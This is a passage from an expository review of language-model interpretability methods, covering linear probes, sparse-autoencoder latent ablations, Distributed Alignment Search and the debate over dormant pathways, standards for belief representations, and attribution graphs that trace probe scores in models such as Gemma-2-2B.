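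They ranked the 16,384 latents of a sparse autoencoder in two ways. The first ranking used each latent's alignment with the probe, measured by the size of w·d_i. The second used the gradient of the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False", which measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the latent's activation. The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 latents and 22 of their top 200. Chance would give 0.6 and 2.4, so the overlap is small but above chance.

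They then ablated sets of latents by subtracting their contributions from the hidden state:

h_new = h − Σ_(i in set) f_i d_i

Ablating 16 latents near the top of both rankings flipped the model's answer for 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped it for 27%. Ablating the same number of latents that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations hadn't made its output incoherent.

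The gap between the shared and probe-only latents was smaller on new statements. When Tiwari and colleagues fitted the probe and rankings on half of the statements and ablated latents on the other half, the flip rates were 12.2% for the shared latents and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. The random control is also weak, because most latents are inactive at any given token, and ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. A fairer control would remove as much of the hidden state as ablating the shared latents does. Ablating the 16 latents most aligned with the probe partly serves as one. It removed 13.9% of the hidden state's length, against 5.7% for the shared set, but flipped fewer answers.

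A comparison of other sets, all with 16 latents except the full direction, makes the result easier to interpret:

| What the ablation removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Full probe direction | 18.1% | |
| Latents chosen to reproduce the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared latents | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
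| Latents with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random latents | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The probe's direction affects the model's answers, but ranking latents by alignment alone is flawed because it ignores how active they are. A selection that accounted for activation, without using information about the model's output, flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. It shared only 3 of its 16 latents with the alignment ranking. The gradient ranking was no better than alignment alone, so the study gives no reason to prefer gradients to probes as a guide to what the model uses.

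The flips did not make the model more honest. In a run of 800 statements, ablating 16 shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, which explains part of the imbalance, but the ablation also flipped a larger share of the "True" answers (12%) than of the "False" ones (4%). Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so about 74 of the 90 flips replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared latents supply evidence for "True", so removing them pushes the model towards "False" whether or not the statement is true.

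Removing more latents didn't always increase the effect. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared latents removed and fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer in the opposite direction. The autoencoder also misses part of the hidden state (its reconstructions had a normalised squared error of 0.21), and the ablation leaves that part in place. Any truth information there could still affect the answer, and ranking the latents wouldn't reveal it.

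### Training a direction on intervention outcomes

The directions so far came from labels, and the interventions tested them afterwards. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), trains the direction on the interventions themselves:

1. Choose a base input, a source input, and the answer the model should give to the base if only the property took the source's value.
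2. Interchange the two hidden states along the current direction v and run the rest of the model.
3. Adjust v to make the chosen answer more probable, keeping the model's weights frozen.
4. Repeat over many pairs, then test v on new ones.

The share of test pairs that give the chosen answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. To swap more than one direction, DAS learns an invertible matrix R that changes the coordinates, swaps some of the new coordinates and changes back:

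h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source]

Here, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere. The researcher chooses how many coordinates to swap, but Boundless DAS, a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number as well.

DAS provides a useful reference point for a probe. In the birth-year experiment by Emneby and colleagues, for instance, it showed how much a single direction could change the predicted decade, and the best ridge probe came close to that effect. But even a perfect DAS result can have more than one explanation. The original DAS study found a subspace that perfectly controlled whether a network judged that one word, such as "poodle", entailed another, such as "dog". Further analysis showed that this subspace could be broken down into representations of the two words' identities.

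### Waking a dormant pathway

Because DAS searches for any direction that produces the right answer, it can find one that works in a way the model normally doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden coordinates:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third coordinate carries x to the output. The first varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always zero.

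Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Interchange along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's value, although the third coordinate did not change. The base and source differ by 4 in the disconnected first coordinate, and interchange along v adds half of that difference to the dormant second coordinate.

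Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record which of the two name positions holds the repeated name, and that later heads use this information to predict the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to play little part.

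They trained one DAS direction on that block's neurons and another on the residual stream after the layer, then tested both directions on new names and sentence templates. In the table, a log-odds reduction of 100% would leave the two names equally likely, and a negative value means the swap strengthened the original answer.

| What they swapped | Reduction in log-odds | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
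| All neurons in the feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions eliminated most of the direction's effect. Even replacing all of the block's activations with those from the source sentence had no useful effect.

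The results for the residual stream are very different. Every component that writes to that token adds its output there, so no earlier component can bypass the intervention. No direction in the residual stream was disconnected from all later layers, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that three of the later heads don't read. This made little difference.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that hidden states naturally vary in disconnected directions, and that a faithful direction will often include some of that variation. They show that a test that removes the disconnected part can reject even the third coordinate of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries x. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the output after removal is only 1.8,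 so the interchange keeps 20% of its effect.

In the same calculation, the dormant-pathway direction keeps 40%, which makes the objection look even stronger. But both directions keep their full effect if what is left is rescaled to length one, as the interchange formula requires. The toy network has only one output, so only one direction is left after removing everything disconnected from that output. The network therefore can't show whether the test works in a real model, but it does show that the test shouldn't be the only evidence.

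Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction that changes 4.2% of answers has failed. They had found accuracies of around 85% on a reasoning task in another model, Alpaca. A large relative reduction in log-odds can also be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point. They argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so three with an effect of this size could together change it.

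The reply is most convincing about another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Such a direction can learn to produce one particular answer, such as "Rome", without representing anything general about where landmarks are. Testing the direction on other facts would reveal this.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, DAS reached about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward neurons. The groups disagree about what to call the feed-forward result, but neither number is good evidence that the feed-forward block normally carries the name's position.

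The block may still contain two signals that normally cancel, and the intervention may change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. Repeating DAS with random weights in the tested component is therefore a useful control. If DAS works as well as before, its success is little evidence of what the component learned.

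### How common the problem is

Interventions can activate dormant pathways even when they involve no training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network in which one neuron is inactive for all natural inputs of both classes. Adding the mean difference to an input from class B changes the answer to A, but in one of two cases this works only because it activates that neuron. The paper also reports that mean differences, sparse autoencoders and DAS all moved the hidden states of real language models away from their natural distribution. This isn't always harmful, since later layers may ignore the unnatural part.

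Until recently, nobody could check how often DAS finds the wrong pathway, because the model's real mechanism was unknown. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by adding pathways to four pretrained models with up to seven billion parameters. Without an intervention, these pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers stayed the same. After an intervention succeeded, Liu and Chen switched the added pathways off to see whether the intervention had depended on them.

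In one task, the model had to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". With three of the four kinds of added pathway, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on this task relied mostly on the added pathways. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen made the pathways easy to trigger, so these figures describe how DAS behaves when an easy shortcut exists. They don't measure how often real models have one.

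Measuring how far an intervention moves the hidden state from natural ones did not identify the successes that relied on added pathways. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural hidden state had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. These successes therefore tended to be closer to natural hidden states than the genuine ones were, and a small, normal-looking change was enough to trigger a pathway.

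A better test examines activity in later layers. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range in natural runs that give the same answer. If much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared, the intervention had relied on unusual activity. The test identified the three kinds of pathway with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. It mostly failed on the fourth kind, in which each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

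In the original models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. This suggests that they rarely used the more obvious pathways, but the same criterion detected at most 2.6% of the interventions that used the fourth kind. In Qwen2.5-7B, though, when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using its usual direction and the direction of greatest variance, 49 of its 154 successes on subject–verb agreement relied on neurons outside their normal range.

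### What to report

An intervention experiment is much easier to judge if it reports the following:

| Check | What to report |
|---|---|
| Natural size | The change along v, in standard deviations of natural hidden states, and the effect at several strengths |
| Coherent output | The share of valid answers, and how often each answer occurs |
| Random controls | Random directions with similar variance, or active latents that remove as much of the hidden state |
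| Matched controls | A direction for a correlated property, such as text probability for truth, and a swap of the whole component |
| Held-out prompts | Results on new names, topics and templates, including how many answers changed |
| Unrelated behaviour | Accuracy or loss on text where the property shouldn't matter |

Checking only that a model still gives valid answers after an intervention is a weak test. A model that answered "True" to everything would score as perfectly coherent on the measure Tiwari and colleagues use, so the frequency of each answer also matters.

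The tests of unrelated behaviour should also cover different contexts. Grant and colleagues add a context signal to their small network. Normally, the signal changes the answer to a third class, C, only when it is above 1, but after the intervention a signal above 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tried only signals of 0.75 or less would conclude that the intervention had only changed the answer from B to A.

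## Tracing how the model produces what the probe reads

Suppose interchange along a toxicity probe's direction at layer 20 changes whether a model refuses a request. This is good evidence that later layers use something along that direction. It doesn't show which later components read the value. It also doesn't show where the value came from, because the intervention overwrites it whatever its source. The value might come from a slur detector in the first layer, or from attention heads that identify who is insulting whom. The difference matters because a slur detector would also give a high score to a news report that quotes a slur.

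### What it takes to represent a property

Before tracing the mechanism, one can ask what it takes for a model to represent a property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. She offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition, and uses probes to test for each.

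Activations pass the information test if a probe has a low enough cross-entropy on new texts. The reason is that

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy

Here I(Z; h) is the mutual information between the label Z and the hidden state h, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains given h. If half of the reviews are positive, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits then shows that the hidden states carry at least 0.7 bits of information about sentiment.

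The use test is an ablation that must make every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. The output must then get worse "in an expected way". For example, after "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Erasing the subject's number should move both towards 50%. If the model instead gave 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its output might be worse, but it would still be treating the subject as singular.

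Harding asks for every plausible probe because nobody knows how the later layers decode the property, so the probes have to be used as substitutes for those layers. She suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample, which works only if the probes differ. An L2-penalised linear probe has a single best solution, so training it ten times on the same data gives ten identical probes. In the earlier example where the hidden state was (y, 10y) and the probe was fitted to rescaled coordinates, deleting that probe's direction would make all ten probes' predictions uncertain, although a refitted probe could still recover y perfectly. One remedy she mentions is to set random input coordinates to zero during training, which pushes a probe to use every copy of the information.

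Linear probes may be good stand-ins for the way a model reads its own hidden states. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, point out that the output layer is a linear map, and so is the step in which attention copies information between tokens. They prove that if a model reads a feature through such a map, the feature must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. However, a feed-forward block can read a feature non-linearly, and the proof does not cover that case. In one of their experiments, a small transformer with a non-linear output network did division in modular arithmetic with about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states was about 20% accurate.

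A probe's accuracy also depends on how the property is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) gives the example of a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes were 62 to 75% accurate at classifying pieces as black or white, but reached 99% when classifying them as the current player's or the opponent's. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, location, feature and dataset.

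Harding's third test is for errors. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a part-of-speech probe labels "waltzes" a verb. The error about the word could be in BERT's hidden state or in the probe. To find out which, one would change the hidden state until the probes label the word a noun, without disturbing other properties. If BERT then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, its hidden state had probably misrepresented the word. A probe's accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, because the label "verb" is scored as a probe error in both.

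Philosophers disagree about whether this third criterion is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that a test for representation doesn't need it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses an older problem with basing representation on information. On Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that a review is positive only if the review is positive, so it could never misrepresent the review. Mutual information avoids this problem because it is an average, so hidden states can be informative about sentiment in general and still be wrong about one review.

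### Standards for a truth probe

Some researchers describe probes for truth as reading a model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for this, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the probe is usually right about statements that the model should know.
- *Coherence*: its answers fit together logically and don't depend on phrasing.
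- *Uniformity*: the same way of decoding works for different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation as one would rely on a belief.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe tracks truth, because other properties can coincide with truth in the dataset. In earlier work, the two philosophers tested truth probes on common facts and found that accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60% when they added negated sentences, even when the probes had seen some other negated sentences in training. Coherence alone isn't sufficient evidence either, because "most Westerners believe this" could satisfy much the same logical constraints as "this is true".

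It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation of truth than whether it uses one of grammar. If we change the hidden state at "People" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than "are". But the effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goal, since an honest model and a deceptive one could use the same belief to give opposite answers.

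The truth directions that Marks and Tegmark found in LLaMA-2 meet some of these standards better than others:

| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Information or accuracy | Strong, since the probes separated true statements from false ones |
| Coherence | Mixed, since plain and negated statements had somewhat different directions |
| Uniformity | Fairly good, since directions fitted to cities also worked for Spanish words |
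| Use | Strong, but only for answering "TRUE" or "FALSE" |
| Misrepresentation | Weak, since steering caused wrong answers and did not correct existing ones |

Herrmann and Levinstein think the last criterion is redundant for beliefs, because anything that represents truth could assign a statement the wrong truth value. A direction could meet all five criteria without anyone knowing which parts of the model compute it.

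### Tracing a score back to its sources

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, introduce a method for finding those parts, called Concept-Targeted Attribution. They give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model may sensibly continue with the word "removed", and an explanation of that word wouldn't necessarily explain how the model recognised the toxicity. The method therefore explains the probe's score instead:

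1. Fit a mean-difference direction θ to the last token's hidden states at each layer. Choose a layer where the average score of the positive examples rises steeply.
2. Replace the model's feed-forward blocks with a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates them.
3. Hold the attention weights and other non-linear steps at their values for the current prompt, so that the paths between the transcoder's latents are linear.
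4. Work backwards from the score θ·h, calculating how much each latent contributes directly and through later latents. Keep the latents that account for 80% of the effect.
5. Build a second graph for the same prompt, with the next token's score as the target.
6. Remove the latents that appear in only one of the graphs, or in both, and measure what happens to the probe's score and the next token.

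A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing a vector from itself. Its latents therefore describe what the block does. Palit and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks:

z_l = ReLU(E_l x_l + c_l)

m_k ≈ b_k + Σ_(l≤k) D_(l→k) z_l

Here x_l is the input to the block in layer l, z_l holds the latent activations, m_k is the output of the block in layer k, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices E and D and the constants b and c are learned. A cross-layer transcoder can use one latent to represent a signal that lasts through ten layers, while separate transcoders for each layer might use ten.

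In an invented example, an "insult" latent in layer 2 has an activation of 3. Each unit of activation adds 0.5 directly to the probe's score, for a contribution of 1.5. Each unit also adds 0.4 to the activation of a "hostile tone" latent in layer 10, and each unit of that latent's activation adds 2 to the score. This indirect path contributes 3 × 0.4 × 2 = 2.4, so the "insult" latent contributes 3.9 in total.

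### Separating the probe's score from the next token

These are the results of the removals in Gemma-2-2B. Each cell gives the probe's average score, followed by how often the next token changed.

| Concept | Nothing removed | Probe-only latents removed | Output-only latents removed | Shared latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3, 0% | 101.8, 100% | 36.5, 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1, 0% | 28.7, 100% | 0.6, 30% |
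| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4, 0% | −20.9, 92% | −11.2, 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8, 25% | 41.8, 100% | 2.9, 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only latents lowered the probe's score by 60% without changing the next token in any prompt. Removing the output-only latents changed the next token every time but barely affected the score. Researchers can therefore trace and remove causes of the probe's score inside the model, but many of these causes don't visibly affect what the model writes next.

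Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" rely on separate circuits. The table doesn't fully support this, because removing the shared latents lowered the toxicity score slightly more than removing the probe-only ones. For truthfulness, the shared latents accounted for most of the score, and even removing the probe-only latents changed a quarter of the tokens.

Part of the separation also follows from how Palit and colleagues selected the latents. They chose the output-only latents because these mattered for the next token and were not in the probe's graph, so removing them was unlikely to have a large effect on the probe's score. They didn't test the effect of removing random active latents as a comparison, so some of the changed tokens may reflect general damage. The probe-only removals partly control for this, but they involved fewer latents, about 190 for toxicity compared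 with 350.

The next token is also a narrow measure of use, because the model might use toxicity several words later or when someone asks whether the message is offensive. By Harding's standard, one should test for an effect on prompts where toxicity matters to the task, and an unchanged prediction of "removed" is little evidence about those prompts.

The samples were small, at 50 prompts per concept. If none of 50 tokens change, the true rate of change could still be about 6%. Some of the percentages, such as 25% and 67%, can't come from exactly 50 prompts, so they must have been calculated from a different number.

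In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only latents for truthfulness had almost no effect on the score, which stayed at 0.11. The probe was only 55% accurate at the chosen layer and its graph had about 11 latents of its own, so there was very little to trace. For sentiment, removing the probe-only latents changed the score from −0.47 to 2.40. This reversed the score's sign and made its magnitude about five times as large, although Palit and colleagues describe the change as a reduction in magnitude.

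All of these graphs depend on the transcoder that stands in for the feed-forward blocks, so if it misses a feature or merges two, the graph will too. The graphs also hold the attention weights fixed, so they can show what attention carried to the last token, but not why the model attended to those words.

### What the graphs explain about accuracy

Palit and colleagues trained the toxicity probe, which was 90% accurate, on pairs of sentences with the same topic, one toxic and one reworded to be polite. Their tracing suggests that the score still depends on particular words, although they say that the pairs isolate the intent to harm from keywords. Two first-layer latents explained much of the variation in the score, one responding to insults about people's intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs. Rewording a toxic sentence removes the offensive words, so the sentences in a pair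 differ in vocabulary even though their topic is the same.

The reasoning probe may also rely on a shortcut. One latent appeared in the graphs for 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the graphs for prompts that only required recalling a fact. It responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may detect how people phrase such questions rather than the reasoning needed to answer them.

Palit and colleagues also tested whether a graph's shape predicts the probe's accuracy. For each concept and layer, they took 35 measurements, such as how densely connected the graph was and how much of the effect came from a few latents, and averaged each one over 100 prompts. A model trained on these measurements predicted accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer's average accuracy. More accurate toxicity probes tended to have graphs dominated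 by fewer, more active latents.

This correlation may be inflated, because the training and test data contained different layers of the same concepts. Neighbouring layers often have similar graphs and similar accuracies, so the predictor could score well by matching each test layer to its neighbours. In a fairer test, which left out a whole concept, the correlation in Gemma-2-2B was still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning. In Llama-3.2-1B, it ranged from −0.74 to 0.48, so there is no good evidence yet that the method works across models.

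### A probe for whether the model knows the answer

The results differ when the probed property is closely related to the model's task. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly in *SCIURus*. They sampled 32 answers to each question, then trained a probe on the final hidden state before the answer to predict the share that were correct. They wanted to know whether the parts of the model that find the answer also determine the probe's confidence.

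Their main method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run is normal. In the second, they replace the embeddings of the question's subject, such as "Google Street View", with zeros. The third is the same, except that they restore one hidden state or block output from the normal run. If the answer and the confidence depend on the same parts, each restoration should recover the same proportion of both:

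(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_normal − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_normal − p_corrupted)

The probe's confidence is p, and the model's probability for the correct answer's first token is m. Suppose zeroing the subject lowers p from 0.9 to 0.3 and m from 0.8 to 0.1. If a restoration brings p halfway back, to 0.6, it should also bring m halfway back, to 0.45.

Across eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, this formula usually explained more than 60% of the variation in m between restorations. Teplica and colleagues also removed whole attention and feed-forward blocks, one at a time. The change in the probe's confidence predicted the loss of accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 model-dataset combinations. In the median case, though, it explained only a third of the variation. They conclude that the same parts of the network mostly handle both the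 answer and the confidence.

The conclusion is plausible, but some of the agreement would occur even if it were false. The probe reads the vector that the model turns into the first token of its answer, so damage that changes the answer must also change the probe's input. A probe that only recognised famous names would also lose confidence when someone zeroed the name. However, when the answer was part of the question, as with the owner of Google Street View, restoring "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the right answer. Information about the answer and information about confidence also often reached the last token through attention in different layers.

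These results are compatible with those for toxicity. A model needs to recall a fact to answer a question about it, but it often doesn't need to detect toxicity to choose the next word. The studies also work at different scales. A single feed-forward block can contain both probe-only and output-only latents, so removing the block would affect both kinds.

An accuracy score alone would show only that the confidence probe can predict mistakes. The probe might do this by detecting difficult topics, without any connection to the model's attempt to answer. The interventions make it likely that the probe's signal is at least partly connected to that attempt, but they can't identify the exact computation that produces the signal.

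### Building a probe without training it

Tracing explains which parts of a model produce a probe's score. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, instead explain why a particular set of probe weights works. They propose that hidden states combine fillers, such as "actor", with roles, such as "subject". For "the actor will see the chef", the hidden state is approximately

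h ≈ W vec(actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object) + b

Each word and each role has a vector, and ⊗ multiplies every coordinate of the word's vector by every coordinate of the role's vector, giving a matrix. The vec operation writes the matrix as one long vector, which W and b convert into a hidden state. Without roles, "the actor saw the chef" and "the chef saw the actor" would give the same sum because they contain the same words.

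A probe for the subject has to undo these steps. An invented example with two words and two roles shows how. Let actor = (1, 0), chef = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). With words as rows and role coordinates as columns, the sum is

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | 1 | 0 |
| Chef | 1 | 1 |

To extract the subject, the probe needs the vector u = (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Taking the dot product of each row with u gives 1 for "actor" and 0 for "chef". The weight of −1 only cancels the object, much as a sentiment probe can use a negative weight to cancel the effect of a review's length.

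The full formula for the probe's weights is

W_probe = F(uᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺

where W⁺ approximately reverses W, the middle term extracts the filler, and F compares it with every known word. The bias is −W_probe b. Probes for the subject and the object use the same F and W⁺ and differ only in u.

Zhang and McCoy fitted these vectors to the hidden states at the full stop in three language models, including Qwen3-8B and OLMo2-13B. The approximation explained at least 60% of the variance, and probes built from the formula were about as accurate as trained probes. In small recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of numbers, the constructed probes did badly at the same positions as the trained ones. The structure can therefore help explain why a probe succeeds or fails and how it relates to other probes.

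Zhang and McCoy also used the fitted vectors to change the subject of a sentence inside the language models. Ordinary activation patching, which copies the whole activation from another sentence, had almost identical effects on the output, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and tokens. Most tokens probably had little effect under either method, which would make a high correlation easier to get. The result still supports the idea that later layers can use this structure.

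The method still needs labels, because fitting the vectors requires knowing which word fills each role. Every sentence given to the language models had a subject, a verb and an object in fixed places, and the sentences used only 77 occupations and five verbs. It is unclear how well the approach would work for ordinary text, or for a property like sentiment, where the fillers and roles aren't obvious.
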